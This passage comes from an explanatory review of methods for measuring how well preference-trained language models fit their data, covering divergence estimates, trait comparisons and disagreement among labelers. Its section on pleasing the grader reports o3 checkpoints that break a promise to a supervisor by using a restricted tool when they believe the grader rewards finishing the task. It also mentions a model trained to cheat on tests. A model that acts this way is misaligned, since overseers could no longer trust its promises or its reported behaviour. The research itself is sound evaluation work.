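| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The unstable k3 values came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained one rarely did. Amini and colleagues recommend the last method in the table. At each position in a sampled response, this method calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, then adds up the results. Its estimate is right on average, never negative and never noisier than k1. But it requires the full list of next-token probabilities from both models, which an outside evaluator may be unable to get.

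### Comparing two sets of responses

An evaluator without access to the policy's probabilities can still compare a set of its responses with a set from the target. To approximate the target, the evaluator can draw several responses from the reference model and keep one, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The approximation is poor with few draws. With two draws at β = 1, this is the same as keeping the preferred response from a single comparison, and C makes up only 16% of the resulting set instead of 37.5%. The preferred responses in a dataset are therefore not a sample from the regularized optimum.

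Exact matches between long responses are rare, so the evaluator needs a way to judge whether different texts are similar. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the evaluator can measure the distance between the two sets of lists. The result depends on which differences the embedding captures. Suppose again that A corrects a user's false belief and C endorses it. An embedding that mostly reflects the topic might place A and C together. The total variation between the reference model and the optimum at β = 1 would then appear to be 0.075 instead of 0.35, and a policy that gave A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and never C would appear to match the optimum exactly.

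Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the policy's responses from the target's. If the two sets are the same size, the best possible classifier is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, p)$$

where TV is the total variation and $p$ is the target. For the reference model and the optimum at β = 1, this is 67.5%. The classifier's log-loss gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence in a similar way, as log 2 minus the lowest achievable loss. Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so on new responses they tend to understate the divergence. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the policy matches its target or that the classifier is weak. High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a classifier can succeed by spotting a difference in formatting that no labeler cared about.

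*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many preference-training losses work somewhat like such a classifier, in that minimizing them estimates a divergence between preferred and rejected responses. The divergence is total variation for the training method KTO and Jensen-Shannon for another method, BCO. But both sets of responses come from the training data, so the estimate measures how distinguishable they are from each other, not how close the policy is to its target.

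The same paper proposes its own distance, which measures how far apart safe and harmful prompts are in a model's internal representations. The representations of the two groups overlap before safety training and form separate clusters afterwards.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues found that models with greater separation resisted attacks better, so the distance is a useful indicator of safety. It is a poor measure of fit, because it uses neither the probabilities of responses nor the strength of preferences. They also found that training on pairs of compliant answers and refusals produced more separation than training on ordinary preference pairs, so two models could each follow their own data perfectly and still get very different scores.

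### The retraining floor

All of these estimates have sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluator draws more responses. Training also adds variation that more responses can't remove, because two runs with the same data and settings will produce somewhat different models if their random seeds differ.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues measured this variation in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised. They were studying a different question, how to divide credit for a model's behavior among the sources of its preference data. The standard method would need a separate training run for every combination of their nine sources, or 511 runs. They proposed training one model per source and combining the results, so they needed to know whether the combined scores were close enough to those of a model actually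 trained on several sources.

Their measure starts from each policy's preference gap, which is the same quantity as the log-probability margin. The discrepancy between two policies is the average absolute difference between their gaps on $M$ held-out pairs:

$$d = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|G_j - G'_j\big|$$

In the three-response example, $d$ is 0.73 between the reference model and the optimum at β = 2. To judge whether a discrepancy is large, Tamine and colleagues repeated the same training three times with different seeds and averaged $d$ over the pairs of runs. They call this average the retraining floor.

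Across four small models trained with IPO, neither changing the order of the sources nor combining single-source models produced a discrepancy more than twice the floor. For the smallest model, SmolLM-135M, training on one source at a time was also compared with training on all the sources together. This table uses the largest variation found between repeated runs of any one procedure, instead of the average.

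| Sources | Discrepancy between procedures | Variation between repeated runs | Pairs ranked differently by the two procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 3.0% |

A discrepancy of 1.30 means that the relative probability of two responses typically differs by a factor of nearly four. Rerunning the same procedure with a new seed can change that relative probability by a factor of about 2.5, so without the third column, a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to the training procedure. The last column shows that a ranking check would detect little of this difference.

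Any measure of fit needs this kind of comparison, because a difference between two training methods means little if two runs of the same method differ as much. Researchers also have to measure the floor separately for each metric and setup. When Amini and colleagues repeated RLHF five times using the k1 approach for the KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence from the reference model varied widely between runs. But average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks varied by only about 0.02 percentage points across five seeds for Cheng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models.

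A small floor doesn't show that the model fits well, since every run could fall short of the target in the same way. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the floor. Changing the seed doesn't change the labels, so a floor that also accounted for variation between samples of labelers would probably be higher.

The discrepancy itself could measure fit if it compared a policy with its target instead of with another run. The target's gap on a pair is the reference model's gap plus the difference in rewards divided by β, so the calculation doesn't need $Z$. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property in training, since the ratios between a target's probabilities identify the whole distribution, provided they cover every response. But on a fixed set of pairs, the policy that gives the unlabeled response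 D 90% of the time would again get a perfect score.

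## Comparing the traits the data favours with the traits the model shows

A divergence reduces every difference between a policy and its target to one number, so it doesn't show whether the policy is too wordy, too agreeable or too quick to refuse. Some researchers therefore study one trait at a time. They choose a feature of responses, such as length, agreement with the user or a political stance, and estimate how strongly the preference data favour it. They then measure how often the model shows the trait before and after training, and check whether the change matches what they would expect from the data.

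### The comparison in the three-response example

Suppose again that response A corrects a user's mistaken belief, B takes no side and C endorses the belief. The trait to measure is endorsing the mistake. Two of the three pairs include C, and if all three are equally common in the data, C wins 82.5% of its comparisons. The reference model endorses the mistake 10% of the time. Perfect training raises this to 21% at β = 2, 37.5% at β = 1 and 71% at β = 0.5.

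An evaluator can predict the direction of the change from the data, but needs to know β to predict its size. If a trait adds $b$ to the score of responses that are otherwise equally good, the regularized optimum multiplies the odds of showing the trait by $e^{b/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, a mild preference of 55% to 45% would raise a trait from 20% of responses to 65%. A model may therefore have learned its data correctly even if it shows a trait far more strongly than people seem to favor it.

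Evaluators measure traits in the model's own responses, so this approach would detect a policy that usually gave the unlabeled response D, if D differed on the trait. But very different policies can match on any single trait. For example, a policy that gave A 62.5% of the time, C 37.5% of the time and never B would endorse the mistake exactly as often as the optimum at β = 1.

### Estimating which traits the data reward

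Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use the same measure for the data and for models. A judge model reads each pair and picks the response that shows more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. The researchers compare its choices with the ones people made. Their measure, called strength, multiplies the share of pairs that differ on the trait by the agreement beyond chance. With chance agreement set at one half, as in their software, this simplifies to

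$$\text{strength} = \frac{n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{agree}}$ counts the pairs in which people preferred the response with more of the trait, and $n_{\text{disagree}}$ counts the pairs in which they preferred the other. In the three-response example, the strength of endorsing the mistake is 0.43. To measure a model, the researchers replace people's choices with a rule that always picks that model's response over another model's. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the strength is then the difference between the rates at which the two models show it. The optimum at β = 1 shows the trait in 37.5% of responses and the reference model in 10%, so the strength is 0.275.

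In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, voters most favored structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). They disfavored conciseness (−0.09) and refusals (−0.05). Preferences also vary with the kind of annotator. In MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labeled each pair, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. All else being equal, a model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels should therefore become wordier than one trained on the experts' labels.

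Findeis and colleagues also compared the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that had competed on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). Arena voters favor both traits much less strongly than these numbers, but training can amplify a mild preference. The researchers worked from released responses, not training records, so the match is only suggestive. The Arena version was also far more enthusiastic (0.95), but enthusiasm is not among the five traits that voters favored most.

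A list of traits drawn up in advance can leave out important ones. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its list from the preference data. The method converts the two responses in each pair into embeddings, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", based on the pairs where that feature is strongest. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

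In predicting which response people chose, these few features achieve about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They also partly match the reasons people gave. For 5,000 pairs whose annotators had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

On Chatbot Arena, refusals had the strongest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. This is compatible with the strength of −0.05 that Findeis and colleagues found, because refusal distinguished the responses in only 16% of the pairs, and 16% of −0.31 is about −0.05. Strength measures how much a trait matters across the whole dataset, so it can be small even when people strongly prefer or dislike a rare trait.

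Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair take the same view of religion, the labels can't show which view people prefer. PRISM and Community Alignment differ in what they can measure, although annotators for both were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give answers reflecting diverse values, and they differed more in content.

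One dataset can also favor a trait that another disfavors. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favor responses that take a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavor them. Developers often mix such datasets, so the traits to expect from the trained model depend on the proportions.

### What a reward model picks up

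In RLHF, the data reach the policy through a reward model, so an evaluator can look for the traits there first. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had trained on three other datasets, and the second had trained on those and on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the responses in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers call the other 17, such as eloquence, "spoiler" features. They then fitted the equation

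$$r(x,y) = a_x + \sum_k b_k\,t_k(y) + \text{error}$$

where $t_k(y)$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_x$ absorbs anything specific to the prompt. The coefficient $b_k$, which they call the feature's imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 afterwards, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a harmless response would have beaten an otherwise identical harmful one 30% of the time before training and 89% afterwards. This is clear evidence that the reward model learned a trait the dataset's creators intended. Revel and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained on the reward model would also acquire it.

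They also checked how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. The first model did so for 57% of pairs and the second for 74%, so the second still scored 26% of pairs against the human label, even though it had trained on these labels.

| Before and after training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 48% | 86% |
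| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |

Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", but much of it may not be a failure to learn. In the three-response example, a perfect reward model would disagree with 20% of individual votes, because people choose the less popular response that often. The last column also suggests this. Where the reward model stayed wrong, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. When it did find one, it usually agreed with the reward model over the human label. The 8% of pairs that went from right to wrong are harder to explain this way, though some of those labels may also be noise.

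Changing the tone of responses had a small effect. When another model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different style, the share scored correctly fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when rewriting made a preferred response less positive in tone.

### Following stances through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the policy. Their traits are stances on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate action. They took questions that people in 75 countries had asked for PRISM, removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 per topic, or 550 in all. One question was whether to close the gates and stop immigration.

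At intervals during training, the model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives $v_s$, the model's score for stance $s$. The researchers report two measures:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_s(\text{after}) - v_s(\text{before}), \qquad \text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until } v_s \text{ is near its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

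"Near" means within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value of $v_s$. If B counts as neutral in the three-response example, perfect training at β = 1 gives drift magnitudes of +0.275 for endorsing the mistake, +0.075 for staying neutral and −0.35 for correcting the mistake.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. On immigration, the smallest Llama model moved toward whichever dataset it was trained on. WildChat raised its neutrality by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that the change took only 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised its support by 0.15 and left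 its neutrality almost unchanged.

The researchers then trained these models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO, and report that the models' stances stayed largely the same. The table shows how support changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

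A well-fitted model should change only slightly here. When Bhatia and colleagues classified the preference pairs, they found that the preferred and rejected responses usually took nearly the same stance, so training on the labels would do little to shift the model's stance in either direction. An evaluator who looked only at the model could have mistaken the small changes for a failure to learn.

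However, the paper's description of the drift as "minimal" is generous for SimPO's 0.27 on climate action. Neutrality fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. One possible cause is a drop in refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples. A model that learns from UltraFeedback to be more helpful may refuse less and so express more opinions. If so, the fall in neutrality would reflect training for helpfulness rather than political preferences in the data.

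Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a similar comparison at a much larger scale. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had gone through every stage of training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The two versions of each model scored very similarly throughout.

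The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini, and it concerns all later training, not just preference training. They don't estimate how strongly the later data rewarded these traits, so the result can't show whether the later stages failed to teach safety or had little to add.

### Reversing the labels

To test whether preference training can change a model's stance at all, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained one copy of a model with the supportive responses marked as preferred and another with the labels reversed. Both copies were trained on the same text, so any difference between them beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the labels. An untrained model would be a worse control because it was trained on neither the labels nor the text.

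The table shows how much the favored stance changed in the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. The supportive rows give the change in support, and the opposing rows give the change in opposition.

| Topic | Labels favor | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
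| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Opposition | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Racism | Support | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Racism | Opposition | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The paper's main text gives 0.46 as the change in support for immigration under the reversed labels. The full results in the appendix show that 0.46 was the rise in opposition, and that support fell by 0.06.

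DPO clearly moved responses in the direction of the labels on most topics. On immigration, the copy trained on supportive labels ended with 0.59 more support than the copy trained on opposing labels. But neutrality fell by 0.51 in the first copy and 0.40 in the second, so both became more opinionated. If only one copy had been compared before and after training, all of that change would have seemed to come from its labels.

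Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly instills those it doesn't, because DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model. The results in their appendix don't support this as a general claim. On abortion, the reversed labels raised opposition by 0.90, slightly more than the original labels raised support. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81 and support by only 0.30.

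The differences between methods are also hard to interpret, because which method had the larger effect depended on the starting point. PPO hardly moved the models that started from WildChat. For models that started from Alpaca, the paper reports that reversed labels raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 with PPO and by 0.26 with DPO. The appendix prints identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, probably through a copying error, so it's unclear which model these figures describe. The starting point might have mattered so much because PPO learns only from responses that the policy produces, and there are few opinions to reward when a model mostly stays neutral.

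Training settings are another possible explanation. The researchers trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so DPO's larger drifts may partly reflect larger training steps, although the researchers followed earlier recommendations for each method and varying SimPO's target margin made little difference. SimPO's rise of 0.15 on immigration was no bigger than the 0.18 reported for UltraFeedback, whose pairs barely differ in stance, but the 0.18 may come from a different model.

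Drift time is of little use when a stance hardly changes. PPO changed the model's support for immigration by 0.00 under supportive labels, but the drift time was still 0.34, because even a nearly flat line has a highest or lowest point.

Movva and colleagues used label reversal to repair a dataset. They trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on Chatbot Arena's labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it picked the safe response only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They used the feature for refusals to find pairs in which voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples raised safety accuracy to 46.2% and left the other scores about the same. The responses hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that training on those labels had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers.

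### Mistaken labels and missing traits

All of these studies use a language model to recognize traits. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 responses, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time. Revel and colleagues are less confident in their labels, some of which changed when a different model did the labeling.

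Random classifier errors mostly shrink the measured difference, as random errors in a judge's verdicts do with win rate. Errors that depend on style are more serious, because training changes style too. Bhatia and colleagues cut responses off at 256 tokens. If training made answers longer, the classifier might receive the argument for one side without the qualifications that followed, which would look like a change of stance.

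For racism, labels favoring opposition raised both support and opposition, while labels favoring support slightly lowered support. These strange results may come from the wording of the question. GPT-4o had to decide whether a response "supports the given topic of racism", and it may not have consistently classified responses that support efforts against racism.

A label can describe responses accurately and still miss the trait that annotators were reacting to. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or center. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people disliked these responses because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. If so, the trait to check for in the trained model is staying on topic, and a model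 that avoided the environment even when asked about it would have learned the wrong trait. Findeis and colleagues likewise say that by "encouraged" they mean only that a trait correlates with people's choices.

A model can also show a trait that its training data doesn't favour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* finds that removing the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent it. The number of examples that contain a trait may therefore be a bad guide to whether the model will have it, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

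### Matching the data by pleasing the grader

Two models can show the same traits for different reasons. In a well-known reinforcement learning experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right and ignore the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in language models. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model. If the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one can behave identically.

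Their test changes the model's beliefs and leaves the task alone. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards trait $f$ and developers who want the opposite, and for the other copy the roles are reversed. (The researchers avoid simply stating this in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.) A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

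$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developers want } f$$

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the job without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

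| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who tested the late version while it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, but this honesty largely disappeared when the belief changed.

The method passed two checks on models with known tendencies. On a set of short programming tasks, three models that the researchers had trained to please the user, the grader or the developers each sided most with the party it was trained to please. On a choice of coding style, the grader gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original. But the invented documents have side effects. Both sets made the early version of o3 break its promise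 less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The o3 versions came from training focused on capabilities rather than on preference pairs, so these results don't tell us how common reward-seeking is after DPO or ordinary RLHF. But they show why matching traits are weak evidence about what a model has learned. A reward-seeking model fits its preference data well in the narrow sense that it produces the responses the data favours, but its traits may change once it believes that nobody is grading it or that graders want something else. An evaluator could check for this by changing those beliefs and measuring the traits again.

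Examining the model's internal activity may not settle the question either. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) describes training small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from this activity the feedback a response would have received, then comparing the estimates with the real feedback. Close agreement would suggest that the model represents its feedback accurately, but a model that was only optimizing for its grader's approval would also need an accurate representation of that feedback.

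## Measuring fit when people disagree

Most of the measures described so far compare a model with a single set of preferences pooled from all the labelers. This is reasonable if labelers disagree only by mistake. If they want different things, a model can match the pooled preferences exactly and still suit none of the labelers.

### One average from two opposed groups

Suppose two equally large groups label the three-response prompt. The first group has the preferences used so far, choosing B over A and C over B 75% of the time, and C over A 90% of the time. The second group has the reverse preferences. In the pooled labels, every pair splits 50 to 50, so a reward model gives all three responses the same score. The regularized optimum is then the reference model, whatever the value of β.

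| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for the pooled labels | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Optimum for the first group at β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Optimum for the second group at β = 1 | 0.844 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

A policy that learned nothing would predict an even split on every pair. It would have zero divergence from the pooled target and the lowest possible log-loss, 0.693, even though each group leans 75% or 90% one way.

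Ordinary preference data can't reveal the problem, because one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong, opposed preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats preference training as a kind of voting. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions. If everyone in the example judged A against C twice, independently, each person's two votes would agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

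When a dataset includes information about its annotators, an evaluator can also compute results separately for each group, as Imai and colleagues did with margins. This shows only differences along the recorded traits, and people who share all of those traits can still disagree sharply.

### Distortion

Pooled comparisons also hide how much an answer matters to each person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume that each person $i$ has a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model when choosing:

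$$P(i \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y_1)-u_i(y_2)]\big)$$

The number η (eta) measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but in DPO β is a different quantity, a training setting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues use η in their survey, which avoids the confusion.

The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio

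$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method learns}}$$

given unlimited comparisons. The allowed policies are those within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best of them.

No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 from one comparison per person. Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible responses. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.01. With these group sizes, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

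Gölz and colleagues prove that the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in this setting is

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. It grows because choices that follow utility more reliably give less information about its size. If people always choose the response they value more, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label.

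| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D(\eta)$, the best possible | $D(\eta)$, the best possible |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η for large η; at most $D(\eta)^2$ | Grows at least exponentially with η, and has no bound under some ways of choosing pairs |

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. The allowed policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the learned policy must win at least half the time against it. This limits how far the learned policy's average utility can fall below the highest.

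RLHF has no such safeguard because it reduces all the comparisons to one score per response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, these scores rank responses by how often people preferred them to the alternatives in the dataset. The ranking can therefore depend heavily on which alternatives each response was compared with.

Another example has three new responses, X, Y and Z, with η = 10. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the other two responses at 0. If almost all comparisons are against Z, then X wins 0.022% of them and Y wins 0.025%. RLHF therefore scores Y above X, although X's average utility is 500 times Y's. This ranking does no harm if the policy can answer Z. But if the reference model almost never gives Z and the KL limit keeps it rare, the choice is between X and Y, and RLHF favors Y.

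The exponential bound comes from a constructed example in which the compared responses differ greatly from those the reference model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the compared responses come from the reference model, so the bound may not apply to datasets built that way.

Distortion describes what a method guarantees, not how well one trained model fits its data. A model trained with RLHF may serve its users very well, while a failed run of Nash learning may produce a model that serves them badly. A model can also fit the labels perfectly and still have low average utility, as in the example with the special response, where a policy that treats all responses as equally good predicts every vote share correctly.

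### Measuring the loss for each group

Calculating the ratio for a policy requires people's actual utilities, or something close to them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use ratings as a substitute in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and generated one comparison per person for training. They used held-out ratings to compare each policy with the best fixed mix of coffees for each of six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home.

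For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average ratio of 1.28. An untrained policy that served all four coffees with equal frequency had a better ratio, 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers' method, which gives different groups different mixes, had a ratio of 1.08.

In a second study, a language model playing various personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The ratios were 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.74 for the untrained policy and 1.07 for the new method. The untrained policy did much worse here partly because two of the answers were false. Both studies involve choosing among a handful of fixed options, not training a language model. The researchers also selected the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings. The ratios treat one person's rating of 8 as equal to another's.

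### Matching the division of opinion

Another approach makes the disagreement itself the target. Four authors of the social-choice survey had earlier proposed a way to do this with a set of reward functions instead of one. In that work, on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues give each reward function $r_j$ a weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher. If $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, the error is the average over pairs of

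$$\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big] - p\Big)^2$$

With the two opposed groups, one reward function could rank C first and A last, and the other could do the reverse. If the two functions have equal weight, they split evenly on every pair and the error is zero. Either function alone would have an error of 0.25. A developer could train a separate policy on each function, so each group would have a model that suited it.

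The functions need not correspond to real groups, though. Six functions, one for each possible order of A, B and C, would also split evenly on every pair. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true groups can't be recovered from pooled votes, and look only for a set of functions that reproduces the vote shares.

They trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single function that always votes with the majority. The gains leveled off at about six models. The baseline is weak because it must put its whole vote on one side of each pair. When people split 63 to 37, the average majority in one of the datasets, its error is at least 0.137. A single Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have this limit because it predicts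 percentages. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a few viewpoints can cover the disagreement than that a single reward model can't predict it.

Pairwise calibration also tests the reward functions, not the policies trained on them. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tests a policy. Its method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), has the model state a position and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss moves the probabilities of the positions toward their shares in the population. The other applies DPO to responses given a position, so that people with opposed views no longer push the probability of the same response in opposite directions.

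The researchers built conversations from an international opinion survey and trained separate models for three countries. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the positions of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the survey answers.

| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
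| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model away from the population, even though the preferred positions in its training pairs followed the survey. A perfect DPO learner would do the same, although Yao and colleagues describe the result as DPO struggling with conflicting preferences. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 between two positions, the preferred positions appear in that proportion, and the rejected position is always the other one. Fine-tuning has already taught the reference model this split, so its odds for the majority position are 1.5. DPO multiplies those odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which gives the majority position a probability of 69% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. A large distance from the survey may therefore mean that DPO followed its objective closely.

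GDPO's advantage in the table is unsurprising, since it trains directly on the survey shares. The table also covers only the stated position. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of GDPO's responses contained the position stated before them.

### Distance to survey answers

Survey answers often have an order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for this reason, because it counts how far along the scale probability has to move as well as how much. For answers numbered 1 to $N$,

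$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big|F_p(i) - F_\pi(i)\big|$$

where $F_p(i)$ and $F_\pi(i)$ are the shares of people and of model answers at or below $i$. Suppose A, B and C form a scale from correcting the user's mistake to endorsing it, and 10% of people rank A first, 25% B and 65% C. A model that shifts 20 points from C to B has a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, and one that shifts them from C to A has a distance of 0.4. The total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

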